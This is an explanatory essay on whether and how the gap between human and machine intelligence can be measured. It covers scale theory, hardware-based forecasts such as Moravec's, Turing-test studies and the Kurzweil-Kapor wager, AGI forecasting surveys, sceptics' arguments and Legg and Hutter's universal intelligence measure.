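# Measuring the gap between human and machine intelligence, and whether it narrowed in the 2020s

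## What it would mean for the gap to narrow

People have compared artificial intelligence (AI) with human intelligence since the field's early days, but for decades they did so one task at a time, such as playing chess. Language models broadened the comparison. These AI systems learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and most are trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The same model can attempt a law exam, a translation and a programming job, so it has become reasonable to ask whether machines are catching up with people overall, as forecasters had long said they would during the 2020s and 2030s.

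Here, the gap is the difference between a machine's result and that of a stated group of people on the same measure. Even with this definition, "the gap is narrowing" can mean three different claims, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

The most modest claim is that machines are gaining on people on particular tests. The evidence usually comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a human baseline, which is the score a particular sample of people obtained on it. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists answer about 70 per cent of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. A machine whose score rose from 40 to 60 per cent would have gained on those specialists on that test.

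A bolder claim is that machines are gaining in general ability, meaning whatever allows a system to do well on tasks it has not yet been tried on. Gains on tests do not establish this. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, gives the example of chess, where computers reached superhuman level in the late 1990s. Go seems similar, but machines took another twenty years to match people at it, using a completely different approach. If the chess result had reflected a rise in general ability, Go should have followed quickly.

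Evidence that the gap is narrowing does not show that machines have drawn level with people, or that they will by some date, because a gap that halves every year never closes. A system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions differ. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) points out that "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. He checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held only where the definition rests on task performance. He selected and scored the definitions himself, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but it is hard to dispute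 that the same facts can lead to opposite verdicts under different definitions.

### What a measurement has to keep fixed

Any claim that the gap narrowed needs a quantity that humans and machines share. Psychologists build and check their tests on people, and Hernández-Orallo warns that such tests lack "measurement invariance" beyond the human population, so equal scores need not reflect equal ability when the test-taker is not a person. Somebody who solves forty word puzzles can usually solve a forty-first with slightly different wording, but the language models he discussed often could not. His examples end in 2021 and do not describe current systems, but the concern does not depend on them, because a score reflects an ability only if the link between the two holds for that kind of test-taker.

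The comparison also has to specify which humans it uses, since the same machine score can be higher than the scores of a sample of crowd workers and lower than those of a sample of specialists.

To show that the gap narrowed, researchers have to compare people and machines on the same test at two or more dates. This is difficult because most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them, and researchers then write a harder one. Suppose machines trail people by 5 points on the old test one year and by 40 points on the new one the next. These figures don't show that the gap widened, because they come from different tests. The old human baseline is little help either, since it applies only to the old questions. Ho and colleagues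 address this by fitting a statistical model that puts the difficulty of benchmarks and the capability of AI systems on a single numerical scale, so that one can compare two systems that never took the same test.

Last, showing that the gap has narrowed requires knowing the size of the error in the scores. If a machine answers 70 per cent of 200 questions correctly, and the questions are a random draw from a larger pool, the score has a standard error of about 3 points. If a rival scores 73 per cent on another such draw, the difference may be luck. Human scores are often less reliable. The faults that Romero and colleagues list in published baselines include small convenience samples, different questions for people and machines, and no statement of uncertainty.

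How much an error in the human score matters depends on the claim. If *h* is the human score and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the machine's earlier and later scores, the gap shrinks by (*h* − *m*₁) − (*h* − *m*₂) = *m*₂ − *m*₁, which doesn't depend on *h*. An inaccurate human baseline therefore doesn't affect the finding that a machine gained some number of points on people, as long as the baseline stays the same. But it can easily invalidate the finding that the machine drew level, because that depends on whether *m*₂ reaches *h*.

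### What follows from order alone

Whether arithmetic on test scores means anything depends on the kind of scale. The usual classification comes from the psychologist Stevens (1946), who sorted scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* by the rescalings that leave their meaning intact. Length can be measured in inches or centimetres, for example, so a conclusion about length should hold in both. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives this as the principle behind the classification. Perrier (2025) applied the classification to AI in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*. Three of Stevens's kinds of scale matter here.

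| Scale | Harmless rescalings | Example in Stevens | Example in Perrier | What it adds for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that preserve order | Hardness of minerals | Rank on a leaderboard | Direction, if people stay fixed |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit | Ability score from a statistical model, with an arbitrary zero | Pace, and the fraction closed |
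| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Periods of time | Training time, energy use | Statements such as "half the human level" |

Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he remarked that they are meant to approximate interval scales. Order alone doesn't give the size of a gap, but it can show that the gap has narrowed. Suppose people's score on a test stays at *h* while a machine below them improves from *m*₁ to *m*₂, so that *m*₁ < *m*₂ < *h*. Replacing every score *x* with *f*(*x*), where *f* is any increasing function, preserves the order, so *f*(*m*₁) < *f*(*m*₂) < *f*(*h*). Therefore *f*(*h*) − *f*(*m*₂) is smaller than *f*(*h*) − *f*(*m*₁), and the gap has narrowed on every scale that ranks the results the same way. Overtaking also holds on every such scale, because if *m*₂ is greater than *h*, then *f*(*m*₂) is greater than *f*(*h*).

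The human score *h* has to be one person's score or the group's median, because a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can change whether a machine is above the human mean, but not whether it is above the median. For example, if three people score 10, 20 and 90, their mean is 40, and a machine that scores 30 is below average. If we average the logarithms of the scores instead, the human average corresponds to a score of about 26, so the machine is above average. The machine beats the median person, who scored 20, on both scales.

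The order of scores alone doesn't show how fast a gap is closing. Suppose people score 100 on a test and a machine scores 20, 40 and 60 in three successive years. The gap has fallen from 80 to 40, so half of it has closed, at a steady rate. If only order matters, we can just as legitimately square every score, which gives the machine 400, 1,600 and 3,600 against a human 10,000. Now a third of the gap has closed and progress is accelerating. If we take square roots instead, 59 per cent has closed and progress is slowing down. The ranking is the same in all three versions, so choosing between them requires some reason to believe that equal steps in score are equal steps in ability. Anyone who says that AI progress on a test is speeding up has assumed that they are, which makes the test an interval scale, usually without mentioning it.

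A common attempt to supply a unit of ability is item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Researchers disagree about whether it succeeds. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes two camps. One treats the odds of a correct answer as a meaningful unit, so that one student's odds can be twice another's. The other replies that any order-preserving transformation of the estimated abilities gives an equally valid model. The second camp seems right about fit to the data, so any reason to prefer one version has to come from outside the test. Time does have a meaningful unit, since a two-hour task takes a person twice as long as a one-hour task, but that doesn't show that the longer task demands twice the ability.

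So far we have assumed that human ability stays fixed. When both sides change, rank order alone may not even show whether the gap narrowed or widened. The economists Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, met this problem in American schools, where every group of children improves from year to year. They illustrate it with a test of three skills that children master in sequence, taken by two groups of twenty. In each group, two people have mastered nothing and two have mastered everything. Of the remaining sixteen in the weaker group, fourteen have one skill and two have two skills. In the stronger group, two have one skill and fourteen have two. If each skill counts for one point, the gap is 0.6 points, or 0.73 standard deviations. If the second skill counts for almost nothing, the gap disappears. If only the second skill counts, the gap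 is 1.20 standard deviations. All these scorings put the forty people in the same order. Using real reading scores, a follow-up by Bond and Lang found that order alone is consistent both with a small gap in kindergarten that then declines and with no gap at first and a significant one later.

Comparisons with machines mostly avoid this problem because researchers usually reuse a human baseline that was recorded once. The comparisons become vulnerable to it when researchers recruit new people or let them use AI tools. Hernández-Orallo thinks researchers should allow such tools, because maths exams allow calculators.

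### Two abilities and several gaps

General ability raises a further difficulty, because somebody has to combine the results of more than one test. In an invented example with two abilities, people score 100 on each. A machine starts at 60 on the first and 0 on the second. Some years later it scores 200 on the first and still 0 on the second.

| Way of combining the two abilities | Machine, before and after | People | Gap, before and after |
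|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 30, then 100 | 100 | 70, then 0 |
| Average, with no credit above the human level | 30, then 50 | 100 | 70, then 50 |
| Worst ability only | 0, then 0 | 100 | 100, then 100 |

By the plain average, the machine now matches people. By the capped average, it has closed two sevenths of the gap, and by its worst ability, it has closed none of it. All three results are correct, but they answer different questions. The plain average lets strength in one ability offset weakness in the other, which is sensible if the question is how much useful output a machine can add and the two abilities can substitute for each other. The capped average suits the question of how much of the human range a machine covers. The worst ability is the right measure for a job that needs both abilities at every step, such as surgery, where skill with a scalpel cannot make up for being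 unable to see.

Another weakness of the average is that it depends on units. Suppose a different laboratory marks the second ability out of ten times as many points, so that people score 1,000 on it and the machine still scores 0. The human average is now 550, and the gap in the plain average, which previously fell from 70 to 0, falls from 520 to 450. Setting the human score to 100 on every ability removes the clash of units, but it is itself a decision about weights. Hernández-Orallo remarks that nobody can average 90 per cent on ImageNet (a test of image recognition), 72 per cent on Winogrande (a test of working out what a pronoun refers to) and 570 points at Pac-Man. He would convert each result to a percentile of the human population before combining them. He concedes that even this leaves the problem of scale unsolved, because a test on which people barely differ would then count differently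 from one on which they differ widely.

Perrier goes further, concluding that a single linear scale of capability might not exist, because one system can beat another on some tasks and lose on others. Even without such a scale, the machine in the example above improved on one ability and slipped on none, so the gap did not widen under any rule that never penalises improvement. This is a weak conclusion, compatible with anything from no progress to full parity. If the machine had improved on one ability and slipped on the other, even the direction of the change would have depended on the rule.

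### Why the test has to come first

Someone who picks the rule after seeing the scores can choose one that gives the answer they want. This is a particular worry in AI because people have tended to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it, a pattern known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler gave its best-known formulation in about 1970. In *CV*, a page on his website, he corrects the usual misquotation and gives his words as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". After IBM's Deep Blue defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics attributed the win to brute-force calculation. People have responded to language models in the same way. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, recounts a dinner with a former academic who was impressed by the new models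 but asserted in the same conversation that they are clearly not intelligent.

Taken literally, Tesler's sentence makes the gap permanent by definition, and no measurement could bear on it. But it would be unfair to assume that every revision of the tests is made in bad faith. Chess turned out to be a poor guide to other abilities, as the long wait for Go showed, and it was reasonable to conclude that a machine could play it without having much of what people had hoped the game would measure. It is a mistake, though, to drop a test after a machine has passed it and then count that as evidence that the gap is as wide as ever. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and collect only tests on which machines are already known to have done well, which will always make the gap appear closed.

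Evaluators can guard against both by naming the test, the human group, the rule for combining results and the threshold before the scores come in. But developers can build a system for a test they know, and questions or answers that circulate in public can end up in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Hernández-Orallo describes an arrangement called sandbox evaluation that partly avoids these problems. Developers receive a practice environment instead of sample questions. The evaluators disclose the tasks only after training ends, and the system must then attempt them without further adaptation.

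## Who predicted that machines would draw level, and by what test

### Computing power as the yardstick

To predict when machines would draw level with people, some researchers estimated how much computing the human brain does and worked out when a computer would do as much. The best-known estimate comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. The retina sends the rest of the brain about a million signals, each marking an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. To match the retina, a computer therefore has to carry out

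1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second,

which is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec put the size of the brain at about 100,000 times that of the retina. If every part of the brain does as much computing for its size, the whole brain does 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This check is weak because Moravec gave no independent reason for choosing that fraction.

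Moravec reasoned that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer just to imitate one person, so he asked when a machine costing about $1,000 would reach 100 million MIPS. AI researchers in 1998 worked with about 500 MIPS, so computing power had to grow 200,000-fold, which takes between 17 and 18 doublings. Computer power had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, the doublings would finish in about 2033, 2024 and 2016 respectively. Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

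Moravec had once been much more optimistic. In his 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he suggested that human equivalence was possible "perhaps by the next decade". Moravec (2004) later described in *Robot Predictions Evolution* how his figures had changed.

| When he made the estimate | Operations a second to match the brain | Machine he had in mind | When he expected it |
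|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A project on the scale of Apollo | In about 10 years |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, given the effort spent on weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The last tenfold increase in Moravec's estimate came from a change in how he scaled up from the retina to the brain. In the 1980s he scaled by the number of neurons, and in the 1990s by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. But when computing power doubles every year or two, a tenfold error moves the predicted date by only three to seven years.

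The hardware Moravec predicted arrived roughly on time. In 2022 Nvidia launched the RTX 4090, a graphics card that cost about $1,600 and performs about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, though these are not quite the instructions Moravec was counting. Large computers had passed his 1980s figure of 10 trillion operations a second long before. In 2004 Virginia Tech exceeded it by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Speed alone didn't give that cluster human abilities, and it doesn't give them to a graphics card running a video game.

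Moravec's forecast also depended on the premise that the programs would follow once researchers had enough computing power. His evidence was that AI made little progress from 1960 to 1990, when its programs ran on about 1 MIPS, and that machines began to read text and recognise speech soon after more power became available. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, believed instead that existing computers were already sufficient and that researchers lacked theoretical breakthroughs. The rise of language models favours Moravec's view, since the models improved greatly as developers used more computing power. He also anticipated that large computers would do the training and smaller ones would run copies of the result.

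Computing power can't measure the gap, because the only figure for people is Moravec's own estimate, and two machines with identical hardware can have completely different abilities. Moravec didn't rely on it alone either. He pictured human skills as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within half a century, so by about 2048. People who quote his forecast for the 2020s often omit this later date. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) also started from estimates of the brain's processing power, and argued that superhuman machines would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

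### The Turing test and the wager on 2029

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also extrapolated the price of computing, but he tied his date to a test of behaviour. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he repeated the date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). According to AI Impacts' summary of the 2005 book, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected the software to come from studying the brain. Scanners were doubling their resolution every year, and he thought working models of the brain would soon follow. Developers of language models instead trained them on text. If Kurzweil's date turns out to be right, it will be largely for reasons other than his argument about software.

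Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, drew on Kurzweil's argument that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially. At the end of 2011 he published a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AGI, with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. He said that no single test would be enough and that he wanted a wide range of tasks. He would accept that a machine had AGI once determined critics could no longer find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the machine cannot. This standard is demanding because a machine with even one lasting weakness would fail it.

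Kurzweil's test goes back to a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass as the human, and must decide which is which. Turing introduced the idea through a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the often-quoted pass mark, fooling 30 per cent of interrogators for five minutes, comes from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000.

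Turing left so much open that Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor had to write their own rules when they bet on the outcome in 2002. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), Kurzweil and Kapor each name one member of a committee, and those two choose a third. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Each judge then interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours apiece, which comes to 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to clear two hurdles:

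- At least two of the three judges must conclude that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils.

Kurzweil wins if a computer passes both tests before the end of 2029. The human foils, whom the judges compare with the computer, may not use machine intelligence of any kind, even on an external computer.

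The committee would run at least three such trials in a session, but the general rules don't state how many the computer has to win. The number matters a good deal because there are so few judges. Suppose each judge independently has a probability *q* of taking the computer for a human. The chance that at least two of the three judges make this mistake is 3*q*² − 2*q*³. If *q* is 0.3, the computer has a 22 per cent chance of clearing the first hurdle in any one trial, but a 52 per cent chance of clearing it at least once in three. If one success were enough, a computer that most judges recognise could therefore still clear this hurdle.

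### What Turing tests have found

In an early test of a modern language model, Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games with its best instructions, compared with 66 per cent for human participants. In 2025 the same researchers released results from the harder version, in which the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time and must decide which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, who played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. The researchers then ran a replication with 15-minute games. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50 per cent.

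| System | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

The "persona" was a set of instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The models did much worse without it, when they received only a description of the game and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. ELIZA served as a check that the interrogators were paying attention, since it would also have scored about 50 per cent if they had been guessing at random.

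It is less clear what the 73 per cent measures. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, and mostly made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. Not knowing something was among the most reliable signs that a witness was human, so to pass, a model has to leave much of its knowledge out of its answers. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. He and Jones also reject the view that the models relied on simple tricks, because each had to seem more human than the real person it was up against. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't make the result a measure of intelligence. A score above 50 per cent means that the machine fits the interrogators' idea of a person better than the real people did, and that idea will change as people get used to chatbots.

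Later tests have given mixed results. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to struggle in Finnish, because it would have seen less Finnish in training and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written form. They ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026 and let the model write its own instructions. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games and wrong in 16, and the other three were not counted because the judges were too unsure. Judges who relied on colloquial language did worst, since they took slang as a sign of a human author. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges typically asked only about five questions. The sample is also too small to support a firm conclusion. The researchers had decided in advance that the model would pass if the verdicts did not differ significantly from chance, and with 36 games the judges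 would have needed about a dozen more right verdicts than wrong ones to show a difference.

Speech is harder to fake. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports tests in which listeners judged the most convincing English-speaking system to be human 38 per cent of the time, and real speakers 87 per cent of the time. For Chinese, the figures were 37 and 70 per cent.

None of these studies would settle the wager. Jones and Bergen's interrogators had at most 15 minutes to divide between two conversations, while Kapor and Kurzweil's judges have two hours with each candidate. The interrogators were students and online workers, whereas a committee with members from both sides picks the wager's judges. The interrogators also had to pick one of two partners as the human, but a judge in the wager can decide that all three foils are human and the computer isn't. Kurzweil has been strict about this. When the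 organisers of a 2014 competition announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, he posted a transcript of his own conversation with it and rejected the claim.

Forecasters expect Kurzweil to win his bet with Kapor. In September 2025, 524 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its members' predictions, gave an 85 per cent chance of a yes to *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor* (2020). For a stricter test, which Metaculus calls long, informed and adversarial, the median predicted date was April 2029, with a range from September 2026 to December 2033.

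### An exam against graduate students

Another Metaculus question, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), uses an exam instead of a conversation. A machine competes against three graduate students from the 25 best research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. Three expert interviewers spend two hours asking all four the same questions, chosen to favour the students. Participants may use the internet but may not consult other people. A disinterested outsider marks the answers without knowing who wrote them. The machine passes if it outscores at least two of the three students.

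The students in the comparison group are far above the average adult, but the test is easier to pass than the word "parity" suggests. A machine exactly as good as the students would finish in the top two of four half the time, and organisers could run the exam more than once before 2040. The exam also covers only what someone can show by answering questions for two hours, which leaves out long projects and manual work.

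In October 2024 the median forecast on Anthony's question was 97.5 per cent, from 1,386 forecasters. The mean was 83 per cent, so a minority must have given much lower numbers. In November 2025 the forecast was 96 per cent, from about 2,800 forecasters. A forecast this high cannot rise much with new evidence of AI progress, so a question with an earlier deadline is more informative. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a small prediction market on the same exam, put the chance at 74 per cent in May 2026.

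### What researchers expect, and how the wording matters

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will reach human level. Its surveys define this as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that no major disruption interrupts science. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of this happening by 2061. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists that date alongside 2060, from a separate survey in 2019. The 2022 AI Impacts survey also gave 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers brought the date forward to 2047. The survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026 gave 2042.

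The predicted date was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 16 in 2026, so it came 29 years closer in a decade. Researchers changed their minds, probably because language models surprised them, but this is only indirect evidence about the machines. The record on particular tasks suggests they had reason to be surprised. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts with what happened. Forecasters expected a machine to write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, in 2026, but it happened in 2021. They correctly predicted that a machine would write a high-school history essay in 2023. They expected a machine to answer factual questions better than an expert a year before one did.

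The Forecasting Research Institute reports later dates from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. In the June 2026 update, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median "superforecaster", a person with an outstanding record of prediction, expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. Multiplying that by the 50 per cent chance that a median date implies gives only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. This is rough, because the medians of two answers needn't belong to the same person. The survey also uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires a system to be better than the professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

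| Forecast | What the machine has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kapor and Kurzweil's wager | Pass as human in two-hour text interviews | 85% before 2030 |
| Metaculus parity question | Outscore two of three graduate students in a two-hour exam | 96% before 2040 |
| AI Impacts, every task | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2042 (2026 survey) |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Be able to take over every occupation completely | 50% by 2116 (2023 survey) |
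| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

Much of the disagreement over dates arises because forecasters were answering different questions. Someone can consistently expect a machine to beat graduate students in an exam before 2030 and no machine to outdo a first-rate professional in every desk job before 2050.

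Definitions don't explain all of the variation in forecasts. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues put the automation of every task in 2047 and of every occupation in 2116. The 69-year gap is strange, because an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Perhaps people think of short, separate pieces of work when they read "task" and of a colleague's whole working life when they read "occupation". Researchers also gave earlier dates when the survey asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent than when it named a year and asked for the chance. Differences of this size make it unwise to treat a date such as 2042 as accurate to within a decade.

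Forecasts on Metaculus have also been unstable. In 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* reported an expected date of October 2031 for a strong form of AGI. That form requires success in an adversarial Turing test and a robot that can assemble a car from instructions. A year earlier, the forecast had been mid-2057. By July 2026, after three years of rapid progress, Metaculus's list of questions gave October 2032, a year later than the 2023 forecast.

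### The sceptics' arguments

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who helped to develop the neural networks behind modern AI, accepts that machines will eventually reach human level. He doubts that language models will get them there, because text contains too little of what people know about the physical world. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he supported this with a calculation based, like Moravec's, on the eye. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 million bytes a second. The total is about 10¹⁵ bytes, some fifty times the amount of text used to train a large language model at the time. Counting bytes probably overstates the case, since children who are blind from birth grow up to be as intelligent as others. The argument is stronger if limited to skills that depend on seeing and handling things, which the exams and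 chat tests leave out.

Others agree that machines are catching up but question how fast. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He advised preparing both for it to arrive next year and for it to arrive after 2040.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks cope well with cases that resemble their training data and unreliably with those that don't. If he is right, a machine can improve on almost every published test and still fail when somebody gives it an unfamiliar problem. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not exist by 2029, and named five tasks in advance:

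- follow a film and explain what is going on in it
- do the same for a novel
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn mathematical proofs written in prose into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win the bet if a machine managed three of the tasks, so cooking a meal was not essential. He did not accept the bet.

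In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects an assumption behind most of the forecasts, that success at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence. She calls this a fallacy because progress on narrow tasks may not lead to general intelligence at all. An essay from the University of Sydney (2026) uses the bar exam to illustrate Hernández-Orallo's worry about human tests, since a good result is evidence that a student will make a competent lawyer, but not that a chatbot will. Mitchell's objection applies best to chess computers and less well to language models, which can do many tasks that their developers never specifically trained them to do.

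## Whether intelligence can be put on one scale

The idea of a narrowing gap suggests a single scale, with machines at one point and people further along. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, drew such a scale with a mouse near the bottom, a chimpanzee higher up, and then a "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side. Bostrom used a version of it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). If all people fall within such a short stretch of the scale, a machine that took decades to match the least able adult could pass the most able soon afterwards.

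Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, rejected the idea of a single scale of intelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argues that minds combine many kinds of thinking in different mixtures, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) accept a continuum of cognition from cells to machines, but they would describe each AI system by a profile instead of a rank. For example, one model may be more accurate than another but easier for a user to talk into an error.

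A calculator, a chess program and a crow are awkward cases for both views. The calculator does long division better than anyone alive but can do little else. The chess program beats every grandmaster but can't play draughts. The crow can do neither, but crows in New Caledonia make hooked tools from twigs to pull insects out of holes. If position on the line depends on the best thing a system can do, the calculator belongs beyond Einstein, which is absurd. If it depends on breadth, somebody has to decide how much each skill counts, and the drawing doesn't show how to do that.

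Some minds can still be ranked against each other, so Kelly's objection goes too far if it means that no two can. An adult outdoes a crow at almost any mental task that both can attempt, and a chess program that plays better than its predecessor and is no worse at anything else is more capable. But whether an adult ranks above a calculator depends on how much arithmetic counts, so anyone who wants a single scale has to decide how much weight to give each ability.

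### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the most ambitious attempt to put intelligence on one scale. Legg is the DeepMind co-founder whose forecast for AGI centred on 2028, and Marcus Hutter is a machine learning theorist. Drawing on a large collection of existing definitions, they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed that definition mathematically.

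In Legg and Hutter's setup, an agent acts repeatedly, and after each action its environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, two coins are tossed and the agent is rewarded for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, but an agent that learns well and keeps seeing two heads will suspect a bias and change its guess. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester can't explain a task to an animal or assume that a machine understands instructions. In principle, this allows a crow, a program and a person at a keyboard all to be tested.

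The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and E contains every environment that a computer can simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The program runs on a "reference machine", and choosing one is much like choosing a programming language.
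- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8 and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024.

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight, because the sum would be infinite. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next one is 58. IQ tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simplicity.

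*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal is incomplete, because a preference for simple explanations is advice about what to believe, and it doesn't follow that simple tasks should count for more when we rate an agent.

The formula gives sensible scores in awkward cases. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one environment with a small weight and the program can do nothing in the others. It ranks below a crude learner that records which actions have earned reward, repeats the best of them 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. A calculator should also score low, since it never changes its behaviour in response to reward. A crow does learn from reward, so it should score higher than Deep Blue or the calculator.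 AIXI, a hypothetical agent devised by Hutter, scores highest because it weighs up every possible environment and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Legg and Hutter don't know where people fall on their scale of universal intelligence. The human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and they accept that people may score no higher than some learning algorithms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent that starts with a good deal of knowledge about the Earth does better there than AIXI, which nobody would trust to drive a car. A machine could therefore overtake people on universal intelligence and still be worse than they are at most of what people do.

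### Why the score depends on the machine that defines it

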